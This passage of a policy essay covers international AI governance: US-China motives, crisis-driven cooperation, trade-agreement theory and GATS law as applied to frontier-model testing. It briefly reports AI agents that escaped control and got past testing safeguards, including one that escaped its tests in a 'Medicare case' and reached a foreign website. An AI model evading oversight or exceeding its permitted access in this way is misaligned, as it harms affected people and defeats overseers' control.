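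Countries such as Singapore, Canada and Australia, often called middle powers, have a second reason to want multilateral rules. They depend on suppliers in the United States and China, and they worry that those two governments will settle the rules between themselves. The Tribune calls the channel between them "a duopoly's switchboard" and warns that talks about strategic stability could become an attempt to write rules for everyone. But it also argues that two suppliers competing for the same customers will find it harder to collude, and that a large customer can play one off against the other.

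Fear of catastrophe and fear of dependence can lead a country to prefer different policies. A country that fears a catastrophe should welcome any agreement that makes American and Chinese models safer, even one it had no part in writing. If it mainly fears dependence, it may prefer cheap Chinese open-weight models that nobody can switch off, although these are harder to govern. A signature on the Call does not show which fear is stronger. Australia has gone beyond signing by planning to make AI companies report breaches, despite the risk of a quarrel with Washington.

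### Distrust, confidence or competition?

These facts fit at least three explanations of why the leading powers have agreed to so little.

Washington and Beijing may both want common rules but each expect the other to cheat. Bessent's statements fit this fairly well. He wants to discuss weapons in the hands of terrorists and AI agents that escape control, but he also says that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Like the governments in the earlier example that trust only their own developers, he could sincerely want joint restraint and still favour racing.

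Or the leading state may expect to do better without common rules. Trump's remark about leading is the best evidence for this. He said, in effect, that the United States had no need of an agreement, not that China would break one. If he is confident of winning, better inspections will not change his mind.

The third explanation is that governments use talk of governance to compete. The analysts Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China does this, and Chinese officials accuse the organisers of Pax Silica of much the same. A government can gain influence by hosting the organisation that writes the rules, or win customers by promising them access. It can also learn about a rival from the talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued in July that a dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

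Future events could help to separate these explanations, because each implies different behaviour.

| Event | If distrust is the obstacle | If the leader is confident of winning | If governance is a way to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors gain a reliable way to check a rule without exposing secrets | Both accept stricter rules | The leader still refuses | Each backs the checks that burden its rival more |
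| The leader's advantage shrinks | Little changes unless trust improves | The leader becomes more willing | Each seeks rules on whatever its rival does best |
| A rival's forum adopts a rule that a government says it wants | It joins if others' compliance can be checked | The leader stays out, the laggard may join | It stays out and promotes its own forum |
| A rule would cost a government's own companies sales | It accepts if its rival's companies bear a similar cost | The leader refuses, the laggard may accept | It refuses, or seeks an exemption |

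No one has yet offered the two governments inspections of the kind in the top row, which would be the most informative test. Trump moved from leaving things as they were to "joint guardrails" in two months, which is a little surprising because Raschka's figures show little change in the size of the lead since July. If he has changed his mind, something other than the lead probably caused it.

China says it wants a UN-centred framework, yet it decided not to sign the Call, which asks UN members to explore one. Competition could explain this decision, and so could distrust, if Chinese officials feared that independent evaluators would pass on what they learned. A country that is behind also has a sincere interest in slowing the leader, so its appeals for control may be both honest and self-serving. The clearest sign that China shares the interest in keeping AI governable would be a Chinese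 ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models. Such a ban would protect people everywhere, including in China, from misuse, and would take away one of Chinese companies' main advantages abroad.

On present evidence, confidence explains the American refusal of general rules better than distrust does, while China's behaviour is consistent with all three explanations. The American and Chinese governments seem to share some narrower interests, especially in avoiding accidental war and keeping weapons away from terrorists. Neither requires the leader to give up its lead, but even on these matters the two governments have so far made announcements rather than rules.

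Officials in the same government may also disagree. Bessent looks forward to exchanging testing methods with China, while Trump says a leader should not open up. KJZZ reports that Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, disagree about selling chips to China. Recent problems may affect which official's view prevails.

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House argue that governments may not coordinate until after a crisis. This follows from their view that the obstacle is the political economy of AI. A disaster might change what companies and governments stand to gain by continuing as they are, but warnings do not.

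Events in 2026 give the argument some support. The leaders who signed the Call cited AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and the text appeared two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. Trump announced the guardrails under pressure from a growing number of US technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A larger incident might lead governments to agree on a treaty, if incidents this small can prompt declarations.

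Negotiations without a crisis can be very slow. According to the Indian Express, a group of government experts first met at the UN in 2004 to discuss how states should behave in cyberspace, and it took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, among them that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure. The next round broke down in 2017. The General Assembly then created two rival groups, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States, and both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since taken over, and the norms are still not binding.

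A crisis could also make agreement harder. If a Chinese model caused it, American officials might conclude only that Chinese models are dangerous, and race harder. Chinese officials could reason the same way about an American model. A crisis would probably do most to bring the two countries together if it hurt both and had no obvious culprit.

Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan because the first serious one might be irreversible, but governments can prepare for one. Liao complains that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war, and says that governments "should do this homework before paying a terrible price". They should also define incidents and capability thresholds in advance. Neither country would lose its lead by doing this work, and officials who had finished it would have a text ready to sign in the weeks after a disaster, when their governments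 would be most willing to agree.

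## Why do states keep common trade rules, and do the same reasons apply to AI?

In the 1920s and 1930s, many countries imposed high tariffs on one another's goods. In 1947, after a depression and a world war, 23 countries agreed on common trade rules by signing the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Eight rounds of bargaining brought average tariffs on industrial goods below 4% (Staiger 2021, *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century*). The members compete for the same customers, and nobody can jail a minister who breaks the rules. Economists have two main explanations for why such countries make trade agreements, and each has different implications for AI.

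### Making foreigners pay

*The WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger 2009) starts with a country that buys enough of a product to affect its world price. When this country imposes a tariff, foreign exporters cut their prices to keep selling there, so they bear part of the cost. This explanation is called the terms-of-trade theory, after the economists' name for the price of a country's exports relative to that of its imports.

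Suppose a large country imports 100 tonnes of a product at $10 a tonne, then imposes a tariff of $2 a tonne. Exporters drop their price to $9, local buyers pay $11, and imports fall to 90 tonnes. The government collects $180, while higher prices cost the country's buyers about $95 more than its producers gain, so the country is $85 better off overall. The exporting country loses $95. Together, the two countries lose $10 because they no longer trade ten tonnes that benefited both.

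If the exporting country imposes the same tariff on an equal trade in the other direction, each country gains $85 from its own tariff and loses $95 from the other's. Both end up $10 worse off than with no tariffs, but a country that removed its tariff alone would be $95 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the two countries can escape by cutting their tariffs together. A small country, however, cannot change the world price, so its own buyers pay the whole tariff. On this theory, small countries would have no reason to sign trade agreements with one another, even if their tariffs were high.

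Governments do not have to believe in free trade to gain from a trade agreement. One government may want tariffs to protect its farmers and another may want the revenue, but each will set them higher than it would if it bore their full cost. An agreement needs to remove only that excess. Similarly, states could disagree about how much AI risk is acceptable and still gain from a rule that stopped each of them from passing part of its risk on to the others.

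Staiger gives some evidence that governments behave this way. Among 15 countries outside the GATT and the WTO at the time, those with more power over world prices tended to have higher tariffs. Five countries that joined after 1995 cut tariffs most on the goods where they had the most power over prices. Both samples are small. Staiger also acknowledges that several studies of the tariffs in President Trump's first term cast doubt on whether foreigners paid them, at least in the short run. If the importing country pays, the tariff gains it nothing at its partner's expense, and the theory does not explain why the country needs a treaty.

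A large difference in size between countries can also hinder agreement. Bagwell and Staiger (2016), in *The Design of Trade Agreements*, note that a country much larger than its partner may prefer a tariff war to free trade, because it can shift so much of the cost onto the other side. An AI leader that expects to win a race is in a similar position. The larger country might still accept an agreement that gave it better terms than free trade, such as one that let it keep some of its tariffs.

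### Tying a government's own hands

The other explanation is that trade agreements help governments resist lobbies at home. A government may know that protecting its steel industry would do the country more harm than good, but expect the industry to talk it into it anyway. Investors expect the same, so they build more steelworks than the country should have. When the industry later lobbies for a tariff, it compensates the government for the damage the tariff will do from then on, but not for the money already wasted on steelworks. The government may therefore want to commit in advance to a treaty that gives it a reason to refuse.

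*A Political-Economy Theory of Trade Agreements* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 2007) combines this commitment motive with the terms-of-trade motive. It predicts deeper tariff cuts where capital can move easily between industries, because newcomers would soon compete away the profits from protection, so existing firms have less reason to fight the treaty.

This theory could give a state a reason to join an AI agreement even if it feared nothing from abroad. A government that expects AI companies to talk it out of requiring safety tests could make the tests a treaty obligation now. An executive order is less secure because a new president can cancel it on taking office, as Trump did with Biden's. But under the same theory, the companies would probably fight hard against the treaty. Few firms can afford to train a frontier model, so newcomers would not quickly compete away what existing developers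 gained from lax rules. The government would also have to want to bind itself, and the American government has shown little sign of this.

Bagwell and Staiger accept that commitment may play a part in trade agreements, but they think cost-shifting better explains how the WTO works. For AI, the commitment motive may matter more to countries that host developers, because developers will lobby those governments hardest.

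### What retaliation can enforce

Governments will sometimes be tempted to cheat, whatever their reason for signing. Suppose two countries trade year after year. Each gets 10 a year if both keep their markets open. If only one raises its tariffs, it gets 12 and the other gets 5. If both raise tariffs, each gets 7. In a single year, each country does better by raising its tariffs whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma version of the AI race. But over many years, the other country can retaliate.

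Let δ be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. At δ = 0 it cares only about this year, and at δ = 1 it cares about both equally. Suppose each country keeps its market open until the other cheats and then keeps its tariffs high for good. A cheat gains 2 in the first year, because it gets 12 instead of 10, and loses 3 in every later year, because it gets 7 instead of 10. The later losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) in the first year's terms. They outweigh or equal the gain if

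δ ≥ (12 − 10)/(12 − 7) = 0.4.

If the breach stays hidden for k years, the cheat collects 12 in each of them before retaliation begins, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.4. Four hidden years therefore require a δ of about 0.8. Other changes to the game also affect how much weight a government must put on the future:

| Situation | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| Retaliation starts after one year and never ends | 0.40 |
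| The breach stays hidden for two years | 0.63 |
| The breach stays hidden for four years | 0.80 |
| Retaliation starts after one year and lasts only one year | 0.67 |
| Cheating on an open partner brings 20 a year instead of 12 | 0.77 |
| Open trade brings 11 a year instead of 10 | 0.20 |

The last row is the encouraging one for AI. Simulations in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) suggest that AI could increase world trade by 34–37% by 2040, and trade in digitally deliverable services by 42%. A country that stands to gain more from this trade would lose more if others shut it out. But AI could also make cheating more rewarding, as in the row above.

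Ordinary impatience does little to weaken deterrence. A government that discounts the future by 5% a year has a δ of 0.95, and the formula implies that retaliation would deter it even if its cheating stayed hidden for 17 years. That seems unlikely for AI, because δ also depends on the chance that the same game will continue next year. If there is an even chance each year that one state gains a lasting advantage that retaliation cannot affect, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and cheating becomes worthwhile if it stays hidden for two years. Leaders who expect to leave office soon may also give the future less weight than their countries would.

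Whether trade-style retaliation would work therefore depends partly on whether leads in AI last, which is disputed. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a leader soon loses its advantage, states will be dealing with one another for a long time, and retaliation has a good chance of working. If the race could end within a year or two, retaliation may come too late.

Real trade retaliation is milder than in the game. A drafter of the GATT's retaliation rules, quoted by Bagwell and Staiger, said, "We have sought to tame retaliation, to discipline it, to keep it within bounds." An injured member may withdraw trade concessions worth roughly what it has lost. When the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, the European Union answered with tariffs that it described as proportionate. Trump also threatened a tariff on European cars but did not impose it during his first term.

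Staiger argues that this is how the system prevents trade wars. A matching tariff takes back what the first country was collecting from foreigners. In the example above, it turned a gain of $85 into a loss of $10. The first country can still keep its tariff for other reasons, but it now bears the cost itself. If members stopped accepting such limits, they could fall into an all-out tariff war, and fear of that keeps them in the system.

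### Where AI safety differs from trade

An agreement on AI safety would face the same temptation to cheat, but would differ from an agreement on tariffs in six respects.

| | Tariffs | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm of a breach? | Mainly foreign exporters | Possibly everyone, including the violator |
| Can others withhold the benefits from a violator? | Yes, by closing their markets | Only some of them |
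| Is a breach visible? | Usually | Often not, especially before a model is on sale |
| Can the violator undo the harm? | Largely | Sometimes not at all |
| Can retaliation be proportionate? | Roughly, by value of trade | Only by using something other than safety |
| Does one defector spoil the result for all? | Rarely | It depends on the danger and the defector |

A government that neglects AI safety endangers its own people as well as foreigners, so AI rules are easier to keep than trade rules as long as the government recognises the danger. But they may be harder to enforce. Exporters who lose sales to a tariff know it at once and press their government to complain. People do not know in advance whether a skipped safety test will harm them, so they do not lobby their government about it.

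Staiger points to a more basic difference between kinds of harm. A tariff hurts foreigners through prices, which an institution can change back, while carbon dioxide does harm through the atmosphere, where trade rules cannot stop it. An engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can control would be like carbon dioxide in this respect, and retaliation would not protect the victims. This weakens the analogy between trade and AI a good deal.

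But a company's decision to take the risk may still depend on prices and sales. If a developer skips tests to reach foreign customers first, countries can remove the reward by closing their markets to it. The analogy with trade is therefore stronger for risks that companies take to make money than for risks that governments take to gain a military advantage.

The benefits of a trade agreement go mainly to the states that take part. In research that Bagwell and Staiger review, rich countries, which did most of the bargaining over tariffs, traded much more as a result of belonging to the GATT or the WTO. Developing countries, which did little of the bargaining, gained little or no trade. A state that stayed out of an AI safety agreement would still get the main benefit, because preventing a catastrophe would protect it too. This weakens the analogy unless members make access to something they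 control, such as their customers, advanced chips or test results, conditional on following the safety rules.

A breach of a tariff agreement is usually easy to see, because governments publish their tariffs and exporters find out at the border what they have to pay. Bagwell and Staiger suggest that negotiators would choose such transparent instruments because they can check compliance. But some trade barriers are harder to see. Park (2011), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies countries that have only imperfect private evidence of each other's hidden barriers and respond with open tariffs. He finds that this can still restrain cheating under some conditions.

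AI safety is more like Park's case, and possibly worse. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself took weeks to record what its agent had done, so a government could break a testing rule without knowing it. A model on sale is easier to check than one in a laboratory, because a foreign regulator can buy access and run its own tests. An agreement modelled on trade rules would work best if it covered things outsiders can observe.

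A government can repeal a tariff in a day. Some exporters may have gone bankrupt by then, but others can take their place. Under WTO rules, a violator generally has to end the offending measure but does not have to pay for past losses. That remedy would work poorly if a developer had released the weights of a dangerous model, since ending the violation would not undo the release. An AI agreement would have to penalise the failure to test a model rather than wait for a disaster.

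A proportionate response to a missing test is also hard to define. WTO arbitrators can estimate how much trade the other side has lost to a tariff, but a skipped safety test usually causes no loss to anyone. Retaliating in kind, by skipping one's own tests, would only add to the danger, so states would have to respond in another way, such as by restricting trade. Proportionate penalties may also be too small to deter cheating when most breaches go undetected. If cheating is worth 2 and inspectors catch one breach in four, a penalty of 2 averages only 0.5 per breach. The penalty would have to be more than 8 to deter cheating.

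Countries that retaliate do some harm to themselves. A country that shuts out a foreign steelmaker can buy steel from someone else. But if it shuts out the developer of the best available AI model, its hospitals and software companies may have to use a worse one, so its government may be reluctant to carry out a threat to retaliate.

Trade rules can survive a few violators. Bagwell and Staiger point out that the WTO acts only when a member complains, so a country that is small in a particular market can probably break the rules there without drawing a complaint. A small country with lax AI rules could be much more dangerous than one that breaks trade rules if a capable developer moved there.

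An AI agreement can still be worth having if one state defects. Suppose each of 20 states has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe if it ignores the rules, and no chance if it follows them. The overall annual risk is about 18% if all of them ignore the rules and 1% if only one does. The agreement would lose most of its value only if the careless developers all moved to the defecting state, or if that state already posed most of the danger. The second possibility is more realistic, because the United States and China have most of the computing power. Negotiators would have fewer states to persuade and monitor than they have in trade, but those two are also the hardest to punish.

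### Why services depend on trust between regulators

Customs officers can tax a toy at the border or test its paint for lead, but they cannot do the same with legal advice, a bank account or an AI model that answers questions over the internet. Governments protect users of services mainly by supervising suppliers, for example by licensing banks and checking engineers' qualifications. Most barriers to trade in services are therefore domestic regulations, many of which exist for good reasons. A regulator that opens the market to a foreign supplier without repeating every check has to trust the regulator in the supplier's own country.

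Governments can also use regulations to protect local firms without saying so. *Services Trade and Regulatory Cooperation* (Mattoo, 2016) reports, using World Bank data on banking and telecoms licences, that governments usually publish their criteria and often give reasons when they refuse, but that a firm that meets the criteria does not automatically get a licence. A government can therefore keep foreign firms out without announcing a quota. Breaches of a services agreement can be almost as hard to see as breaches of an AI safety rule, which makes trade in services a closer analogy for AI than trade in goods, but a less encouraging one.

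Mattoo, an economist at the World Bank, thinks trade negotiators should approach regulation by starting with foreign customers. They have instead treated it as an obstacle to exporters and tried to limit what importing governments may require. Mattoo reasons that a regulator tends to look after consumers in its own country, so it may do little about a bank or data company that harms people abroad. The regulator where those people live may be unable to enforce its rules against the company. Their government then keeps the company out or makes heavy demands, such as requiring it to store data on local servers.

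In *Services Globalization in an Age of Insecurity*, Mattoo (2018) blames "negotiating tunnel vision" for decades of talks that have produced many rules but little real opening. He thinks negotiators have concentrated on trading market access and neglected the regulation that would make governments willing to grant it. He proposes a different bargain, in which the exporting country promises to protect foreign customers and the importing country opens its market in return.

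In one such bargain, the Philippines can vouch for the qualifications of workers it sends to South Korea, and help them return home, in exchange for easier entry. In another, the Safe Harbor agreement, American companies promised to meet European privacy standards, and the EU let them bring Europeans' data to the United States. The EU's highest court struck that agreement down in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, partly because the American government could override the companies' promises and its intelligence agencies had too much access to the data.

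Mattoo's bargain fits the Medicare case better than an ordinary trade deal would. Australia could close its market to OpenAI, but only the American government was able to supervise the tests from which the agent escaped. Under the bargain, Washington would promise to make American developers monitor their tests for harm to foreigners as well as Americans, and Australia would promise to keep its market open. But Washington would have to accept some foreign influence over its rules, which it has refused to do. Australia's market may be too small to change that, though a group of importing countries would have more to offer.

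Experience with services also suggests that such bargains will be difficult. Roy and Sauvé report in *Preferential Frontiers in Services Trade Governance* that, apart from countries that joined later, WTO members have made no new commitments to open their services markets since the Uruguay Round ended in the 1990s. Smaller groups have made many agreements, but these have rarely done much to harmonise regulation. Even countries with similar systems have found it hard to recognise each other's licences and qualifications. AI regulators would start with less experience and, in the case of the United States and China, much less trust.

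Mattoo also warns that if a trade agreement strictly limits how governments may regulate a service, they may decide not to open that service at all. Governments might likewise keep their AI markets closed if a treaty made it hard to exclude an unsafe model. He worries that companies in poorer countries may lose business because foreign regulators do not trust those countries' supervisors. He suggests helping those countries improve their regulation and making standards no more uniform than necessary. Mexico, for example, let people open basic bank accounts with less paperwork, and the number of accounts rose. An AI agreement could similarly set lighter requirements for small developers whose models pose little danger.

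### What to borrow from the WTO

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in trade, nuclear safety, climate change, public health, aviation and shipping. The project, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, favours a system centred on the United Nations. It would borrow mainly dispute settlement from the WTO, with clear rules and binding arbitration that takes account of everyone's interests.

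The WTO works less well than this suggests. In December 2019 its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, no longer had enough members to function because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that lost a case could then appeal to a body that was unable to hear it. Arbitration also helps only after someone notices a breach, so it would do little about hidden ones.

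The World Internet Conference accepts that AI governance cannot simply copy an existing institution. It argues that AI systems generate new content, act on their own, keep changing and spread into many sectors, so their harms travel further and it is harder to say where a regulator's responsibility ends. Much of this is also true of finance, and governments regulate banks across borders. A better reason is that international negotiations usually take years, while AI systems change within months or even weeks. The WTO's Doha Round began in 2001, and two decades later Staiger described it as suspended.

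One way round this is for international standards organisations to review AI safety standards regularly, and for the largest economies to lead in accepting each other's test results and certificates in high-risk areas, as the World Internet Conference recommends. This is close to Mattoo's bargain, and the same lack of trust would hold it back. But a country could start with the regulators it already trusts, without waiting for a world treaty. If Singapore found that another country's tests had missed a dangerous capability, it could stop accepting that country's certificates until the tests improved.

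## What does the law of trade in services already say about AI sold across borders?

Suppose a company in country A sells access to a frontier model over the internet. Country B requires independent testing of every frontier model before release and bars untested models from its market. The company refuses the test, so B blocks its service. The company cannot complain to the WTO itself, so the government of A does.

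The main treaty in the case would be the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The result would depend on what B promised when it signed, how evenly it applies its rule, and whether a milder rule would protect its people just as well.

### What B has promised

GATS, which is part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, distinguishes four modes of supply.

| Mode | How the service reaches the customer | How the company could do it |
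|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | It crosses the border by itself | Customers in B use a model on servers in A |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer goes to the supplier's country | A traveller from B uses the model while visiting A |
| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier sets up in the customer's country | The company opens a subsidiary in B |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | The supplier's staff travel | The company sends engineers to B |

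The company in the example uses mode 1. Countries make separate promises for each mode. Many let foreign insurers open local offices but not sell from abroad, since a local office is easier to supervise. If B had done the same for AI, it could refuse remote sales and require the company to open a subsidiary, which B's courts could also hold responsible.

According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, few GATS duties apply to every service. The most important is most-favoured-nation treatment, under which B must treat A's services no worse than like services from any other country. If B admits untested models from country C, it must admit A's too, unless it listed an exemption. B must also publish its testing rule by the time the rule takes effect, except in an emergency. It cannot avoid these duties by handing the testing to a private laboratory, because GATS covers private bodies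 that use powers delegated by a government.

Two further duties bind B only in the sectors where it has accepted them, which it lists in a document called a schedule. Under the first, market access, B may not limit, for example, the number of suppliers or the amount they sell, unless it reserved the right to do so. Under the second, national treatment, B must treat foreign services no less favourably than its own like services. Applying identical rules to foreign and local firms can breach this duty if the rules give local firms a competitive advantage, but B need not make up for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign.

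If B made no promise in the relevant sector, it could bar the company's model without breaching either duty. Even in a sector where B did make a promise, its ministries could refuse to buy untested models, because these duties and most-favoured-nation treatment do not apply to services that a government buys for its own use.

### A good, a service or many services?

A would prefer to classify the model as a good. The WTO's rules on goods prohibit most import quotas and require national treatment for all products, so A would not need to find a promise in B's schedule. But *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, rejects a general classification of generative AI as goods, on legal and strategic grounds.

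The example is fairly clearly a service, because the customer gets answers and the model stays on the company's servers. A robot containing a model is a good. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether software delivered over a network is a good or a service.

GATS covers measures that affect services, whatever technology delivers them, as the Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*. B would therefore probably fail if it objected that nobody was selling frontier models when countries wrote their schedules in the 1990s. China once argued that its promise on sound recordings did not extend to electronic distribution. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, and held that it did not matter whether such distribution had been feasible when China joined.

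The harder problem is finding the right sector. Many schedules use a 1991 UN list of services, which has entries for data processing and medical care but none for AI. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, so A would want the model to count as data processing.

Chander tests this with an app that uses AI to judge whether a mark on the skin is cancerous. The app processes data, but the UN list's rules give a more specific description priority over a general one, so the app is probably a medical service. A country that opened only data processing could therefore keep it out. A WTO panel questioned this method in a case about card payments, because it is not always obvious which description is more specific. The panel asked instead whether several activities formed one integrated service, which Chander thinks leads to much the same answer.

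A general-purpose model fits neither method well. It can assess a skin lesion, draft a contract and write software, yet each service is supposed to belong to only one category. If the category depends on what the company sells, access to the model looks like data processing. If it depends on what customers do with the model, B's ban could breach its promises on translation but be lawful for medicine.

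B can also be bound by a promise it did not mean to make. In US–Gambling, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The United States denied that it had opened gambling to foreign suppliers, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the US entry for recreational services included gambling.

In her doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Marta Soprana finds that GATS applies to any AI policy that affects trade in services. How tightly it limits the policy is less certain. She finds that this depends on the sector, the type of policy, the body that carries it out, the reasons for it, the mode of supply, and whether AI changes what counts as a "like" service. Governments wrote the rules before most of these questions arose, so neither side in a dispute could be sure of its position before a ruling.

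### Is a ban on untested models a quota?

If B did promise market access for remote sales in the relevant sector, A's most obvious argument comes from US–Gambling. Three American federal laws prevented foreign companies from taking bets remotely. The United States said these were not quotas because they contained no numbers. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero. It upheld a finding that this holds even if the ban covers only one means of delivery, such as the internet.

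A would say that B has likewise set a quota of zero for untested models. B would answer that it admits any number of models that pass the test, so its rule is about quality and not quantity. The Appellate Body recognised this distinction but declined to say in general how to draw it.

B has the better argument, because Antigua's betting companies had no way to qualify, whereas the company in A can take the test. Critics of the ruling think the American laws were ordinary regulation that applied to everyone, and that calling them a quota could put many sensible rules at risk.

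But B's argument is only as good as its testing system. Chander describes a country that bars unlicensed medical diagnosis and has no procedure for licensing an AI, which in practice bans all AI diagnosis. A country could do the same to frontier models by requiring a test that no laboratory can yet perform. An 18-month queue for testing would have a similar effect if models become obsolete in six months.

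### Are the rules the same for everyone?

The question under national treatment is whether B favours its own developers. WTO judges compare services that are "like". In Argentina–Financial Services (2016), the Appellate Body based likeness on how far the services compete with each other. Two frontier models sold to the same customers would usually pass that test. Chander notes that it is less clear whether an AI service is like the same service provided by a human.

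A rule that applies only to frontier models can be unequal in practice. Almost all developers of such models are in two countries, so in most other places the rule would burden only foreign developers. Chander warns that governments can use thresholds based on company size to the same effect. B would do better to base its threshold on what a model can do, and to apply it to any local developer that reaches it. If the rule still put foreign developers at a competitive disadvantage, B would have to justify that effect under one of the treaty's exceptions, because under the Argentina ruling a good reason for the rule would not be enough to rebut A's complaint.

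A country can have good reasons to test foreign AI locally. Chander gives the example of a Volvo system for detecting large animals that at first had trouble with kangaroos because it had not learned how they move. AI trained in one country may make more mistakes in another, and individual customers rarely have enough data to notice. This justifies testing how well a model works in B's language and hospitals. It is a weaker reason to repeat a test of whether the model can help build a biological weapon, since the result should be much the same everywhere.

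### Fair procedures and foreign certificates

Article VI of GATS covers domestic regulation. Where B has made commitments, it must apply its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and decide on a complete application within a reasonable time. It must also offer the company a prompt and impartial review of the decision.

A could challenge the content of the test under Article VI as well, but it would have to show three things:

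1. The test undermines a promise that B made.
2. The test is unclear or subjective, more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, or in itself a restriction on supply.
3. A could not reasonably have expected such a requirement when B made its promise.

The third condition would not help B much if B made its promise in 1994, when nobody expected safety tests for frontier models. B would be in a stronger position if its test followed an international standard, because judges must take that into account, but the standard has to come from a body open to all WTO members. A standard written by the United States and a few allies would therefore count for less, which is a modest legal reason to prefer multilateral AI standards.

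A separate set of rules on licensing and technical standards is meant to make procedures less burdensome and more predictable. WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* lists 70 members that have joined these rules. They could protect the company from needless delay, but they cover how a government runs its tests and do not require any government to test AI.

B could save time by accepting certificates from countries whose laboratories it trusts, which Article VII allows with or without a formal agreement. But if B accepts C's certificates, it must give A a fair chance to show that A's tests are just as good, or to negotiate a similar arrangement. B need not accept A's certificates if A's tests are worse. A scheme that certified whole countries would have to give countries outside it the same chance.

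A small group of countries might want to reserve better access for one another. GATS permits this if their agreement covers a substantial range of service sectors and removes most discrimination within them. An agreement on AI alone would not cover enough sectors, so its members would have to base any preference on the quality of each country's tests rather than on membership alone.

### Is the test necessary?

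If B has broken a promise, it can still defend itself under the general exceptions in Article XIV of GATS. One covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, and another covers measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The public order exception applies only to "a genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A third exception covers measures necessary to enforce laws on matters such as fraud, privacy and safety, provided those laws are themselves consistent with GATS.

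US–Gambling shows how judges decide whether a measure is necessary. They consider how important the government's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, and how much it restricts trade. They then compare the measure with alternatives that restrict trade less. An alternative counts only if the government could realistically adopt it and it would give the level of protection the government has chosen. The government does not have to begin by ruling out every conceivable alternative.

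The United States passed this part of the test. The first panel had ruled against it for refusing to negotiate with Antigua, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding and accepted that the laws were necessary to deal with problems such as organised crime and gambling by children.

Preventing mass deaths is an aim of the highest importance for B. A's lawyers would focus on how much the ban contributes to that aim. Blocking the company's service stops people in B from using the model for fraud or for help with weapons. It doesn't stop the model from escaping its developer's control in A, and the Medicare breach showed that an agent can reach a foreign website even if its maker sells nothing there.

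B could reply that the company will take the test rather than lose customers, which would make the model safer everywhere. WTO judges have accepted a similar argument about goods. In a dispute that ended in 2001, they allowed the United States to bar shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles during fishing, once it agreed to accept other methods that were as effective as its own. But the argument is weaker if B's market is so small that the company would leave instead of taking the test.

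A could also propose these alternatives:

- **Incident reports.** B could require the company to report serious incidents within 72 hours. This restricts trade much less, but a report comes too late if the harm is irreversible.
- **The company's own tests.** B could accept the company's results. It could reasonably answer that its aim is independent testing, because a developer has an interest in passing.
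- **Independent tests in A.** B could accept the results of a competent laboratory in A. This would give the same protection at a lower cost, so B would find it hard to refuse without evidence that the laboratory is worse.

B may have little evidence, since the catastrophe it wants to prevent has never happened. The WTO's agreement on food safety allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, but Article XIV has no such clause. B would have to rely on test results from similar models and on incidents that caused little harm.

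Even a necessary measure fails if a country applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that disguises a restriction on trade. The United States lost US–Gambling on this point because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its ban applied equally to them. B would have the same problem if it exempted a state-owned laboratory or a favoured local firm from testing.

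Chander concludes that WTO law leaves governments room to insist on "locally responsible AI", although he admits that existing rules do not give clear answers about particular measures. The betting case supports him, since the United States could probably have kept its ban if the ban had clearly covered horse racing too. His examples are AI systems that diagnose patients or decide insurance claims, where a regulator can count the mistakes, so his conclusion is less secure for a rule against rare catastrophes.

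### Can B call it a matter of security?

Article XIV *bis* lets a country take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action concerns services for military establishments or nuclear materials, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". B's army could refuse the company's model under the military exception, but a general ban on untested models would need the exception for war or emergency.

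The leading case is Russia–Traffic in Transit, reproduced in part in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025). From 2016 Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked the security exception in the agreement on goods, which has almost the same wording as the one in GATS. Russia argued that each country is the sole judge of its own security and that the panel had no power to review its decision. China, a third party in the case, took the middle position that the panel could review the matter but should use extreme caution.

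In 2019 the panel held that it had the power to decide whether there was an emergency, and found that there had been one between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. According to passages quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a country may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith. Its measures must also meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting those interests. The panel found that Russia met this standard and ruled in its favor.

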